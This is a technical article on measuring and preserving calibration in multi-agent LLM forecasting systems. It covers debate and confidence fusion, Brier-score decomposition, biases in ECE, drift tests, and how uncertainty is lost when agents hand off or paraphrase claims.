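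Calibrating the confidence scores before sharing them did not always help. Lin and Hooi compared calibrated with uncalibrated scores in 16 cases, covering two ways of measuring confidence, two pairs of models and four sets of questions. Platt scaling improved accuracy in 12 cases, made it worse in 3 and left it unchanged in 1. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed accuracy of answers with similar scores, improved accuracy in 5 cases and made it worse in 11.

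A correction can make each agent better calibrated on average and still hide which of two agents is more likely to be right about a particular question. In one case, binning lowered GPT-4o-mini's confidence scores so much that they were far below Phi-4's even when only GPT-4o-mini was right. Before using a correction in a debate, the designer should therefore check that it raises the share of disagreements in which the correct agent is more confident.

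The benefit of sharing confidence may also depend on the models and tasks. When Elahi and colleagues ran their own version of Lin and Hooi's method on their smaller models, it did about as badly as plain debate, lowering F1 on the same four tasks by 3 to 8 points.

### Combining confidence from before and after

A system can combine answers from before and after the agents confer. Elahi and colleagues did this with a method called confidence-gated fusion, which works with two agents and one exchange. They first used a small set of questions with known answers to recalibrate every confidence score. Each agent then keeps its original answer unless its log-odds of being right rise by more than a learned threshold after the exchange. If the two resulting answers agree, the system adds their log-odds. If they differ, it takes the answer with the higher log-odds and subtracts the other's log-odds.

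Suppose the surviving answers have confidences of 0.80 and 0.70. If they agree, the combined odds are 4 × 2.33 = 9.3, which is a probability of 0.90. If they differ, the odds for the more confident answer are 4 ÷ 2.33 = 1.7, which is a probability of 0.63.

Adding log-odds produced overconfident results because it treats the agents as independent, and they aren't. Elahi and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a discount fitted on questions with known answers. The best discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. In the example, the median discount lowers 0.90 to 0.81 and 0.63 to 0.59. Averaged across all the settings for this method, the fitted discounts reduced ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 when confidence came from token probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when the models stated their confidence.

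For two equally accurate agents with correlation r, the sharpening formula multiplies the sum of their log-odds by 1 ÷ (1 + r). By this formula, the fitted discount of 0.65 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54, although it may also correct other kinds of overconfidence.

The exchange did help, since combining only the original answers gave significantly worse probabilities than the full method. Gating the answers without combining them was also significantly worse than the full method. On the yes-or-no reading questions, with token-based confidence, the Brier score was 0.154 for the better single model, 0.174 after plain debate and 0.132 for gated fusion, after the same simple recalibration of all three. Answers given after debate can therefore be worse on their own but still add useful information when the system also keeps the earlier answers. The study covers only pairs of fairly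 small models, so the thresholds and discounts are unlikely to suit a larger panel.

### A rule for deciding

Conferring is most worth trying when the agents have different evidence because they searched separately, received different files or used different tools. When copies of one model have all read the same text, a different model or another search is probably a better use of the money.

A sensible default is for the agents to forecast privately, exchange reasons and documents once without revealing their probabilities, and then forecast privately again. The system pools the two sets of forecasts separately, each with its own sharpening factor. The first pool remains the official answer until the second has a better Brier score or log loss on resolved questions that the designer did not use to fit either pool.

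Testing whether conferring helps takes more questions than many developers will have. If the gain is as large as in Schneider and Schramm's diverse groups with shared information, and varies as much from question to question, a test needs about 270 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the gain is the same size but varies as much as it did in their distributed groups, the test needs about 1,100. The comparison should also account for cost, for instance by giving the first-round pool as many extra independent forecasts as the money spent on the exchange would buy.

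An exchange sometimes turns up a decisive fact, such as the cancellation notice, before the designer has enough results to trust the later forecasts. Going back to the first-round pool of 0.50 would make no sense. The system can instead give the notice to fresh runs of the agents, which haven't seen the discussion, and pool their forecasts as a new first round.

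## Measuring how much calibration is lost from round to round

A panel that confers produces at least two candidate answers, one pooled from the first-round forecasts and one pooled from the forecasts after the discussion. Counting right answers is a poor way to choose between them, because agents can report much higher confidence than before while being right just as often. The designer therefore has to measure calibration at every round.

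### Keeping a record of every round

After the first round, the designer has to keep recording each agent's new probability in every round, along with the messages it had read by then. The designer pools each round's forecasts with the same rule and settings, because sharpening one round's pool but not another's would mix the effects of discussion and sharpening.

The next step is to score every round on the same questions and compare each score with those of the previous round and the first-round pool. A loss of 0.005 per round is hard to notice, but it adds up to 0.02 over four rounds.

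Keeping the questions the same across rounds takes some care because many systems stop a discussion as soon as the agents agree, so the questions that reach a third round are mostly the disputed ones. A third-round score based on those alone will look bad even if the third round did no harm. The simplest fix is to carry the last forecasts on each finished question forward into the later rounds. If an agent fails to answer a question in one round, the designer should drop that question from every round.

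When a question has several parts, Peng and colleagues average the Brier score over the parts first, so that a question with many parts doesn't count for more than the others.

The agents can forecast some questions twice without reading anything from one another, which shows how much of any change comes from having a second try. The designer should also score the agents separately from the pool. An average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident, so an exchange that makes every agent overconfident can still improve the pool's calibration.

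### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes calibration with resolution. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate them:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

To calculate the parts, the designer groups the forecasts by their stated value. Of N forecasts, let nₖ state the probability pₖ, and let oₖ be the share of those events that happened. Let o be the share of all the events that happened. Then:

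- uncertainty = o(1 − o)
- calibration error = the sum over groups of (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = the sum over groups of (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)²

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same in every round. Any change in the Brier score between rounds therefore equals the change in calibration error minus the change in resolution. (Murphy's own name for the calibration error was "reliability", which is confusing because lower is better.)

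Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the last two terms more intuitively by replacing every forecast with the observed frequency for its group, so that forecasts of 0.75 become 0.60 if 60% of those events happened. The calibration error is how much this correction improves the Brier score. Resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than always forecasting the base rate.

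The distinction matters because recalibrating the pooled forecast can reduce its calibration error but can't restore resolution that a discussion has destroyed.

### A worked case

A panel of agents forecasts 200 events. Its pooled first-round forecast is 0.60 for 100 of them, of which 60 happen, and 0.80 for the other 100, of which 80 happen. After the agents discuss all the events, the two forecasts rise to 0.75 and 0.95, but the outcomes stay the same.

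The base rate is 0.70, so the uncertainty is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Each group's observed frequency differs from the base rate by 0.10, which gives a resolution of 0.10² = 0.01 in both rounds. The calibration error is zero before the discussion and 0.15² = 0.0225 afterwards, because the forecasts in both groups are then 0.15 too high.

The last column of the table shows a different discussion, in which the agents talk themselves into giving 0.70 to every event.

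| | First round | After discussion | If all forecasts converge on 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.2225 | 0.21 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.587 | 0.684 | 0.611 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Accuracy is 70% throughout because the panel always considers the event more likely than not. But the first discussion makes the panel's probabilities meaningfully worse, with a Brier score of 0.2225 compared with the 0.21 it would get by forecasting the base rate every time.

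That damage can be repaired because the forecasts still separate the likelier events from the less likely ones. Platt scaling with a slope of 0.53 and an intercept of −0.18 would turn 0.75 and 0.95 back into 0.60 and 0.80. The convergence on 0.70 does less harm to the Brier score, but it can't be undone from the final forecasts, since they no longer distinguish the two groups. It also leaves the ECE at zero, so a designer who tracked only ECE would miss the loss.

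### Why ECE can mislead

In the worked case, observed frequencies match the true probabilities exactly, but in real samples they deviate by chance, and ECE counts every deviation as an error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 200 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, so that each bin holds 20. The observed frequency in a bin then typically misses the true one by several percentage points. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so misses in opposite directions don't cancel. The expected ECE is therefore about 0.07 instead of zero, and with 800 forecasts it is still about 0.035.

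This bias doesn't cancel when the designer compares two rounds, because it is largest for a well-calibrated forecaster and nearly disappears when the true gaps are much larger than the noise. If the true ECE rises from 0 to 0.15 on those 200 forecasts, the measured ECE will rise from about 0.07 to about 0.15, so the discussion will appear to have done only about half the harm it did.

Researchers have proposed several corrections. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) estimates the bias by simulation. Its method repeatedly draws a new frequency for each bin at random around the observed one, recalculates the ECE, and subtracts the average increase from the original figure. This helps most when there are many bins or few forecasts. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cautions that corrected estimates can be slightly negative, and that testing for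 calibration with the uncorrected figure rejects well-calibrated models too often.

Ferro and Fricker (2012) show that the standard calculation of Murphy's calibration error is also biased upward in finite samples, and that no version of the split is free of bias. But the squared version is the better choice for tracking a discussion, because chance adds the same expected amount to a group's squared gap however large the true gap is. As long as the same questions stay grouped together, the bias cancels when one round's figure is subtracted from another's.

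ECE also does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. If 80% of a panel's favoured answers are right, forecasts of 0.70 and forecasts of 0.90 both have an ECE of 0.10. A discussion that moves the panel from 0.70 to 0.90 turns underconfidence into overconfidence without changing the ECE or the Brier score. The designer should therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy, which here goes from −0.10 to +0.10.

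The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a panel gives 0.62 to 100 events, of which 52 happen, and 0.68 to another 100, of which 78 happen. A bin from 0.60 to 0.70 contains both groups. Its average forecast and its observed frequency are both 0.65, so the ECE is zero. Bins half as wide separate the groups and give an ECE of 0.10. Narrower bins hide fewer of these errors, but each bin holds fewer forecasts, so the estimate is noisier. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that bins with equal numbers of forecasts give a less biased estimate than bins of equal width. The designer should fix the choice of bins before looking at the results.

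Binning causes a smaller problem for Murphy's split. If the forecasts within a bin differ, the three terms calculated from bin averages don't quite add up to the Brier score. Siegert avoids this by calculating the terms as differences between Brier scores, and notes that the corrected forecasts can come from logistic regression instead of bins. A designer can therefore fit Platt scaling to each round's forecasts and record how much it improves the Brier score. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it is less sensitive to noise than ten bins, but it will miss errors that a smooth curve can't correct.

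### Comparing rounds question by question

The same lucky or unlucky outcomes affect every round, so the designer should compare rounds on each question and average the differences. In the worked case, when the panel moves a forecast from 0.60 to 0.75, the Brier score improves by 0.0975 if the event happens and worsens by 0.2025 if it doesn't. Averaged over all 200 questions, the score worsens by 0.0225, with a standard error of 0.0095. The 95% interval, 0.004 to 0.041, excludes zero.

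If the designer treated the two rounds as unrelated samples, the standard error would be 0.026 and the interval would run from −0.028 to 0.073. The designer would then conclude that the discussion might have done no harm. An unpaired comparison would need about seven times as many questions to be as precise as the paired one.

The bootstrap gives an interval for ECE and the parts of Murphy's split, which aren't simple averages over questions. Each resampled question should keep its forecasts from all rounds, so that each resample gives a change between rounds. The middle 95% of these changes form the interval. The bootstrap doesn't remove ECE's bias and can increase it, because resampling the questions adds noise. It is therefore best to bootstrap the corrected figures and treat the paired Brier difference as the main result.

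### How many questions it takes

In *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a paper that describes a forecasting benchmark for AI agents, there is a simple formula for the noise in such a comparison. If two forecasts of one event differ by d and the event's true probability is q, the difference between their Brier scores has a variance of

4q(1 − q)d²

The variance is zero if the forecasts are identical, and it grows with the square of the distance between them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use it to work out how many questions are needed to detect an average difference of δ:

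n = 6.18 × 4q(1 − q)d² ÷ δ²

The factor of 6.18 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level. For events with even odds and forecasts that typically differ by 0.15, detecting a Brier difference of 0.02 takes 348 questions, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 1,400.

These figures are optimistic for most designers. A one-sided test is appropriate only if the designer would ignore a change in the other direction. A two-sided test, which can detect either help or harm from a discussion, needs about 440 questions to detect a difference of 0.02. In the worked case, a two-sided test on 200 questions would miss the harm about a third of the time. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent and leaves out any variation in expected gain between them.

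### Five arrangements on 100 markets

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov applied Murphy's split to whole systems of agents in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). They ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, in five arrangements on 100 yes-or-no Polymarket questions, all of which resolved after the model's training cutoff. The questions covered six subjects and were spread roughly evenly across the range of market prices. The agents could see each market's price and price history but could not search the web.

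The arrangements worked as follows:

- **Independent:** three agents forecast separately, and the system averages their forecasts.
- **Debate:** three agents read one another's forecasts and revise them over two rounds.
- **Orchestrator:** a planning agent divides the question among three specialists and combines their work.
- **Pipeline:** one agent does research, a second analyses it, and a third makes the forecast.
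- **Consensus:** three agents keep revising until their forecasts are within 0.05 of one another, for up to three rounds.

Before the experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov wrote down what they expected each arrangement to do to calibration error and resolution.

| Arrangement | Predicted calibration error | Predicted resolution | Observed calibration error | Observed resolution | Brier score | Cost per question |
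|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Depends on first stage | Depends on first stage | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent | Moderate | High | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | Low | Moderate | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | Falls over the rounds | Falls over the rounds | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | Very low around the agreed value | Very low | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.181 | $0.10 |

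The market price, which every agent could see, scored 0.152, and no arrangement improved on it. The two arrangements in which agents repeatedly revised towards one another had the lowest resolution and the worst Brier scores. This fits the concern that discussion removes useful disagreement.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov count three of their five predictions as at least partly upheld, those for the independent, debate and consensus arrangements. That count is generous, because the prediction for debate was about change over the rounds, and the published results give only the final forecasts. Consensus had the lowest resolution, as predicted, but also the highest calibration error. The prediction of a very low error "relative to the convergence point" is hard to test against outcomes. The orchestrator was predicted to be well calibrated but had the second-highest calibration error. The prediction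 for the pipeline would have fitted almost any result.

The differences in calibration error may be entirely noise. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 100 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins would have an expected calibration error of about 0.017, with a standard deviation of about 0.008. All five observed values are close to that, ranging from 0.013 to 0.026. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov draw no formal conclusions from the separate terms and compare the arrangements statistically only on the Brier score.

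Those comparisons were not significant either. On the 94 questions that all five arrangements answered successfully, the smallest p-values from the ten paired t-tests were 0.075, 0.080 and 0.082, for consensus against the orchestrator, the pipeline and the independent agents respectively. These are above the 0.05 threshold, which the usual correction for ten comparisons would lower to 0.005. The 95% bootstrap intervals for the same three pairs excluded zero, but the 99% intervals did not, and the paper treats them as exploratory.

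A few questions had a large influence on the results. One was whether the price of crude oil would hit $100, which it did. The pipeline gave this a probability of 0.85, while debate ended at 0.12 and consensus at 0.15. Another was whether the actress Renate Reinsve would receive a Best Actress nomination, which she did. The consensus agents settled on 0.35, while the other four arrangements gave between 0.83 and 0.87, close to the market price. These two questions account for about two-fifths of the gap between the consensus and pipeline arrangements. The agents may have talked one another out of a right answer in both cases, but with so much depending on two outcomes, the ranking could easily be different on another 100 questions.

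Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that about 500 questions would be enough to settle the comparisons with consensus after correcting for multiple tests, if the true differences are as large as the observed ones. Most of the other comparisons would need between 1,100 and 2,500. The independent and orchestrator arrangements performed so similarly that telling them apart would take more than a million questions, and there is little reason to run a test that large because the independent agents cost a third as much.

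The researchers have published every agent's calls along with the outcomes, so someone could still work out how calibration changed between rounds of the debate.

### A test that needs no outcomes

Several hundred outcomes can take months to arrive. A designer can detect one kind of calibration loss much sooner by checking whether the agents' forecasts drift in a predictable direction, which a rational agent's forecasts shouldn't do.

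Given its present forecast, a rational agent's changes to that forecast average zero. For example, suppose an agent gives an event 0.80 and is about to read a colleague's report that will move it to either 0.95 or 0.50. If 0.80 is the right forecast now, the move to 0.95 must be twice as likely as the move to 0.50, so that two rises of 0.15 balance one fall of 0.30. An agent that expected to end up at 0.95 whatever the report contained should have forecast 0.95 already.

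Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn this property into a statistical test. They measure an agent's movement by the squared change in its forecast, and its uncertainty by p(1 − p). For a rational agent, the average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty. The difference between the two simplifies to

(new − old) × (1 − 2 × old)

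The average is negative if forecasts tend to move away from 0.50, which makes the agents more confident than their changes of mind justify, and positive if forecasts tend to move back towards 0.50.

In the worked case, if every agent makes the same forecasts as the pool, the change from 0.60 to 0.75 gives 0.15 × (−0.20) = −0.03, and the change from 0.80 to 0.95 gives 0.15 × (−0.60) = −0.09. The average is −0.06, but it should be near zero.

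To judge whether an average is too far from zero, the designer divides it by its standard error. This test can be far more sensitive than a comparison of Brier scores because chance in the outcomes doesn't affect it. Even if the changes in the worked case had a standard deviation of 0.15, their average of −0.06 would be more than 11 standard errors from zero, compared with only 2.4 for the rise in the Brier score.

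Augenblick and Rabin recommend using this calculation only when the squared changes add up to at least 3. The total in the worked case is 4.5, but a panel whose forecasts typically moved by 0.05 would need 1,200 changes to reach 3. The forecasts of agents that discuss a question also tend to move together, so the designer should average their results within each question before calculating the standard error.

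### Testing agents, not the pool

The test applies to single agents, because a pool can move away from 0.50 for good reasons. For example, the earlier pair of calibrated agents have independent evidence, and each always says 0.90 or 0.10. Once they share their evidence, both should move to 0.988 if they both said 0.90, and to 0.50 if they disagreed.

An agent at 0.90 can expect its colleague to agree 82% of the time. Its expected forecast after the exchange is 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.90, so it doesn't drift. The average of the two forecasts does drift, because it moves further from 0.50 when the agents agree and stays at 0.50 when they don't. The test result for the average is about −0.058, almost the same as in the worked case, even though both agents updated correctly.

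The test also has weaknesses when applied to single agents. It always counts a change from exactly 0.50 as zero, so an agent that moved from 0.50 to 0.75 after every discussion would pass. The designer should therefore also check the average change among forecasts near 0.50.

Random variation between runs of a model can hide drift. Augenblick and Rabin show that noise in the stated forecasts adds twice its variance to the average. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, the noise adds 0.02, enough to hide a third of the drift in the worked case. One remedy is to take the "old" forecast in the factor (1 − 2 × old) from a separate run of the same agent that never joined the discussion, so that the noise in that forecast is unrelated to the change being tested.

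Human forecasters show the opposite pattern from the worked case. Augenblick and Rabin tested more than 3,000 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project on nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' movement was 20% greater than their fall in uncertainty, which means they changed their minds too much for what they learned. In the worked case, movement is only 27% of the fall in uncertainty.

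### The Martingale Score

A belief that doesn't drift is a martingale, like the beliefs in Choi and colleagues' model of debate. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models with a slightly different statistic, the slope of a straight line fitted to changes in belief against earlier beliefs. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones, which the paper calls belief entrenchment.

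The experiments tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on opinions from an online debating forum, and on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. Each model reasoned step by step or argued against a copy of itself, with one of three kinds of prompt. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated the belief at each step, so the figures reflect how confident that model judged the text to be, which may differ from the probability the original model would have stated.

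When models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 setups. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on conference papers and 0.103 on opinions. A slope of 0.037 has a small effect in a single step, where a belief that starts 0.50 higher than another rises by about 0.02 more. But the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning.

Debate gave less consistent results. On forecasting questions, none of the 18 debate setups had a slope significantly different from zero, and 12 slopes were negative. On conference papers, all 18 slopes were positive, 11 of them significantly. He and colleagues assigned the two copies opposing sides, which may stop an observer's belief from moving further and further in one direction, so their result doesn't show that a panel is safe when its agents are free to agree.

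Among the forecasting setups, those with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. This supports using the slope as a warning sign when outcomes are unavailable, though the researchers could not show the same link for conference papers.

For a panel, the slope has a serious flaw because it depends on how the questions happen to be worded. In the worked case, the forecasts of 0.60 and 0.80 both rise by 0.15, so the slope is zero and the Martingale Score detects no problem. If the designer adds a reversed version of every question, so that 0.40 falls to 0.25 and 0.20 falls to 0.05, the slope becomes 0.6. Augenblick and Rabin's average is −0.06 with or without the reversed versions, which makes it the better default. A designer who prefers the slope should include both versions of every question.

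Neither statistic shows which round was wrong. An agent that hedges at first and corrects itself after discussion drifts away from 0.50, and so does an agent that starts out calibrated and becomes overconfident. An agent that forecasts 0.95 in every round passes both tests, even if it is right only half the time. A failed drift test is therefore a reason to stay with the first-round pool, or to stop after fewer rounds, until outcomes show which forecasts deserved more trust.

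## Carrying the uncertainty through hand-offs and into the final answer

A panel can produce a well-calibrated probability that never reaches the user. Another agent often has to act on the result, summarise it or write it up. The uncertainty can disappear at any hand-off, where one agent's output becomes another's input.

### How doubt disappears in a chain

Suppose a research agent gives claim A a probability of 0.80. A second agent has to judge claim B, which has a probability of 0.90 if A is true and 0.30 if A is false. The probability of B is

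0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78

If the research agent simply states A in its message, the second agent reports 0.90. That is the right answer for someone who knows that A is true, so testing the second agent alone would show no problem with its calibration.

The gap grows a little with each further link. If claim C depends on B in the same way that B depends on A, its probability is 0.77, and the probability of later claims in a long chain settles at 0.75. If each agent passes its conclusion on as a fact, they all still report 0.90.

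*Lost in Communication* tested whether an orchestrator, an agent that directs others, is uncertain about an answer it relays when the agent that produced the answer was uncertain. It applied four standard measures of uncertainty to both agents, using three open-weight models on tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating sizes and using tools. The two agents' uncertainties were only weakly correlated, even when the relayed content was fixed.

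This makes sense because the standard measures reflect a model's confidence in its own output. When an orchestrator repeats a claim, its confidence in the wording can be almost total whether or not the claim is true.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an uncertain decision comes to look certain once an agent turns it into a clean output. In the paper's example, an agent chooses among three search queries, which it might give probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, or of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the same query in both cases, so checking the query alone later can't reveal whether the choice was firm or nearly a tie.

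In another example from the paper, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. If an agent passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, the next agent has no reason to suspect that the question was ambiguous.

### Rewriting changes how certain a claim sounds

When agents mention their doubts, they usually do so in words, which other agents then rewrite. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions that had become broader, such as a result about the patients in one trial restated as a claim about patients in general.

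Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts. Adding an instruction to avoid inaccuracies to the prompt raised ChatGPT-4o's number to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 31 to 24. For full articles, the odds that a model's summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times the odds for a human expert's summary.

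*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured changes in certainty, which is not quite the same as scope. Five models rewrote sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain. The judge's ratings were closer to the average human view than a typical human annotator's were. Depending on the model and task, certainty changed in 13% to 75% of the rewrites. Most of the models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a report named a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the rewrite gave it as the cause.

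With radiology reports, the errors built up over repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

Prompts helped only partly. Three added instructions, including one to preserve the original certainty, reduced the share of distorted paraphrases of scientific sentences from 51% to 40%. They removed most of the upward bias, but many individual sentences still changed. Reducing the randomness of the model's output isn't dependable either. It made broad conclusions less common in Peters and Chin-Yee's study but increased the distortion of certainty in Belem and colleagues' study.

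Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through chains of 100 Gemini 3.0 Flash relays, each instructed to share the important parts with the next agent. In a news story about a library renovation, the city's name survived in every chain, while hedged phrases had a half-life of one relay.

They also wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 relays, the tentative texts had become firmer and the assertive ones softer, leaving all ten close to 4.4.

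Convergence like this is harder to repair than a steady upward bias. If every rewrite made claims sound 10 points more certain, the designer could subtract 10 points, but once strong and weak claims sound alike, nobody can tell from the final text which was which. A hundred relays is far more than most systems use, but hedges disappeared almost immediately. The safest course is to keep the probability out of any text that agents rewrite.

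### What can cross a hand-off

An agent can pass on its uncertainty in several forms:

| What the agent sends | What it preserves | What it loses or costs |
|---|---|---|
| A bare answer | The decision | All the doubt behind it |
| A verbal hedge, such as "probably" | A rough level of doubt, sometimes with a reason | Readers interpret the words differently, and rewriting often removes them |
| A probability | The strength of the belief | The reasons and the alternatives; the number also needs recalibration |
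| Probabilities for all the alternatives, with evidence | Enough for the next agent to update when it learns more | Longer messages and more work for the sender |
| An internal model state | Possibly doubts that the agent didn't put into words | Access to the model's internals, compatible models, and no direct way for people to read it |

A single probability is a big improvement on a bare answer, but it may not be enough when new evidence arrives. *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a software outage that could come from a memory leak, a race condition (a timing error), or a change in an outside service. Suppose an agent gives the memory leak a probability of 0.50, and a later test rules out the race condition. If the agent had given the race condition 0.45 and the outside service 0.05, the probability of a leak rises to 0.50 ÷ 0.55 = 0.91. If it had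 given them 0.25 each, the probability rises only to 0.67. Another agent that received only the 0.50 couldn't tell which figure was right.

Shi and colleagues tested how much of an agent's uncertainty a second program could recover from different kinds of message. The agent was a small model, Qwen-1.5B, which searched the web and answered each question 20 times. A question counted as uncertain if the answers varied widely in meaning. The second program had to identify the uncertain questions:

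| What the second program received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The internal state did best, but the score used in the experiment was a poor one, so the result doesn't show that a number must lose so much information. The researchers' label came from a number, the spread of the 20 answers. If the agent had passed on that number, the second program could have identified the uncertain questions perfectly.

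The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. In a sample of 600 questions, 79% counted as uncertain under a strict definition. If the test used the same definition, a program that called every question uncertain would have been right as often as the one that read a description. The experiment measured whether the agent's answers varied, not whether they were wrong, so it can't show which message leads to better-calibrated final answers.

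For most systems, the best choice is to pass on probabilities for the alternatives, together with the supporting evidence. This works across models from different companies, and people can check both.

### A message record

The probability should travel in a structured record that a program copies unchanged from one agent to the next. Here is a record from an agent that is forecasting a central bank's decision:

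| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The bank will cut its main interest rate at its March meeting |
| Probability | 0.80, after recalibration |
| Alternatives | No change 0.17; a rise 0.03 |
| Sources | February inflation figures; minutes of the January meeting |
| Peers' answers seen | None |

The wording of the claim has to stay fixed too. If a later agent shortens it to "the bank will cut rates this spring", the 0.80 no longer applies, because spring may include other meetings.

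The sources let the next agent notice when two forecasts rely on the same report. Where possible, the record should list the original source, not the articles that repeat it. The last field shows whether the forecast is still from the first round.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) offers some support for sending evidence. Its agents send an orchestrator a summary of their progress and doubts, a request for a change of plan, and the tool results behind them. The researchers removed each part in turn and ran each version twice on the GAIA2 benchmark. Every removal lowered the success rate, and removing the tool results lowered it most.

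A record also has to affect what the next agent does. In the example with claims A and B, the system can ask the second agent for the probability of B if A is true and again if A is false. A program then combines the two answers with the 0.80 in the record and gets 0.78. This is more reliable than giving the agent the 0.80 and relying on it to adjust correctly. The number of true/false combinations doubles with each uncertain claim, so a system should do this only for the few claims that could change the answer.

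### Adding up uncertainty over many steps

In a long chain, a developer may want one score for the whole run. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, proposed a method for a single agent that alternates between reasoning, using a tool and reading the result. It gives each step i an uncertainty Uᵢ, calculated from token probabilities, and a weight Wᵢ. Over N steps, the score is

√((W₁²U₁² + W₂²U₂² + … + W_N²U_N²) ÷ N)

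Suppose three steps have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. A method that used only the last step would report 0.2. SAUP gives 0.49 when every step has a weight of 1, and 0.71 when the middle step's weight is raised to 1.5.

The weights are meant to show how far the agent has strayed. The method measures how closely each step relates to the question and how well the tool's result fits the action. A statistical model trained on human-labelled steps then estimates whether the agent is on track, somewhat off course or far off course.

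Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on three sets of questions, and the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones improved greatly in some cases and hardly at all in others. With GPT-4o, it rose from 0.710 for the best single-step method to 0.809 on questions that required implicit reasoning. Counting all the steps equally gave 0.723, so most of that gain came from weighting the steps differently. On questions that combined several facts, SAUP scored 0.778, compared with 0.772 for the best single-step method and 0.781 for a plain average of the steps.

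SAUP's score ranks answers but isn't a probability, and it can understate the uncertainty in long chains. The formula averages over steps, so ten steps with an uncertainty of 0.2 each get the same score as one such step. But if an answer depends on ten independent steps that each have a 0.90 chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.35. A developer who recalibrates SAUP on past runs should therefore include the number of steps as a second input.

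*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) comes closer to what a chain of agents needs. It represents each output as a point in a graph, with arrows from the earlier outputs that the agent used. It then estimates the probability that each output is wrong, given the uncertainty in those earlier outputs. The calculation that gave B a probability of 0.78 is a simple case of this. The method needs only one run of the system, so it can flag a doubtful output while the agents are still working.

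### An orchestrator that keeps its own probabilities

Papamarkou and colleagues propose tracking the uncertainty in a separate program instead of relying on the agents' messages alone. The program would hold a probability for the question that matters and update it by Bayes' rule each time an agent reports, while the language models would only supply evidence.

Their main example is a system that writes computer code. The program tracks the probability that the code will pass all its tests. When an agent sends a message, the program asks how much more likely that message is if the code works than if it doesn't, a quantity called the likelihood ratio. The update is

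new log-odds = old log-odds + α × ln(likelihood ratio)

The factor α is a reliability weight for the agent that sent the message. A value below 1 makes the message count for less.

The paper gives the rule without numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the code starts with a 0.50 chance of working, and a reviewing agent is three times as likely to approve working code as broken code. If the agent approves, the probability rises to 0.75. A second reviewer built on the same model also approves. With α = 1 for both, the odds are 9 to 1 and the probability is 0.90. If the second reviewer only repeats the first one's judgment, the probability should stay at 0.75, which is the result when α is 0.5 for both.

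A safety checker then issues a warning that is four times as likely for faulty code as for correct code. The odds that the code is correct fall from 3 to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.43. The program can now decide whether to run the tests. Suppose releasing faulty code costs 100, rewriting it costs 20 and running the tests costs 2. Releasing the code untested has an expected cost of 57, and rewriting it immediately costs 20. Testing first and rewriting only if the code fails costs 2 + 0.57 × 20 = 13.4 on average, so the tests are worth running.

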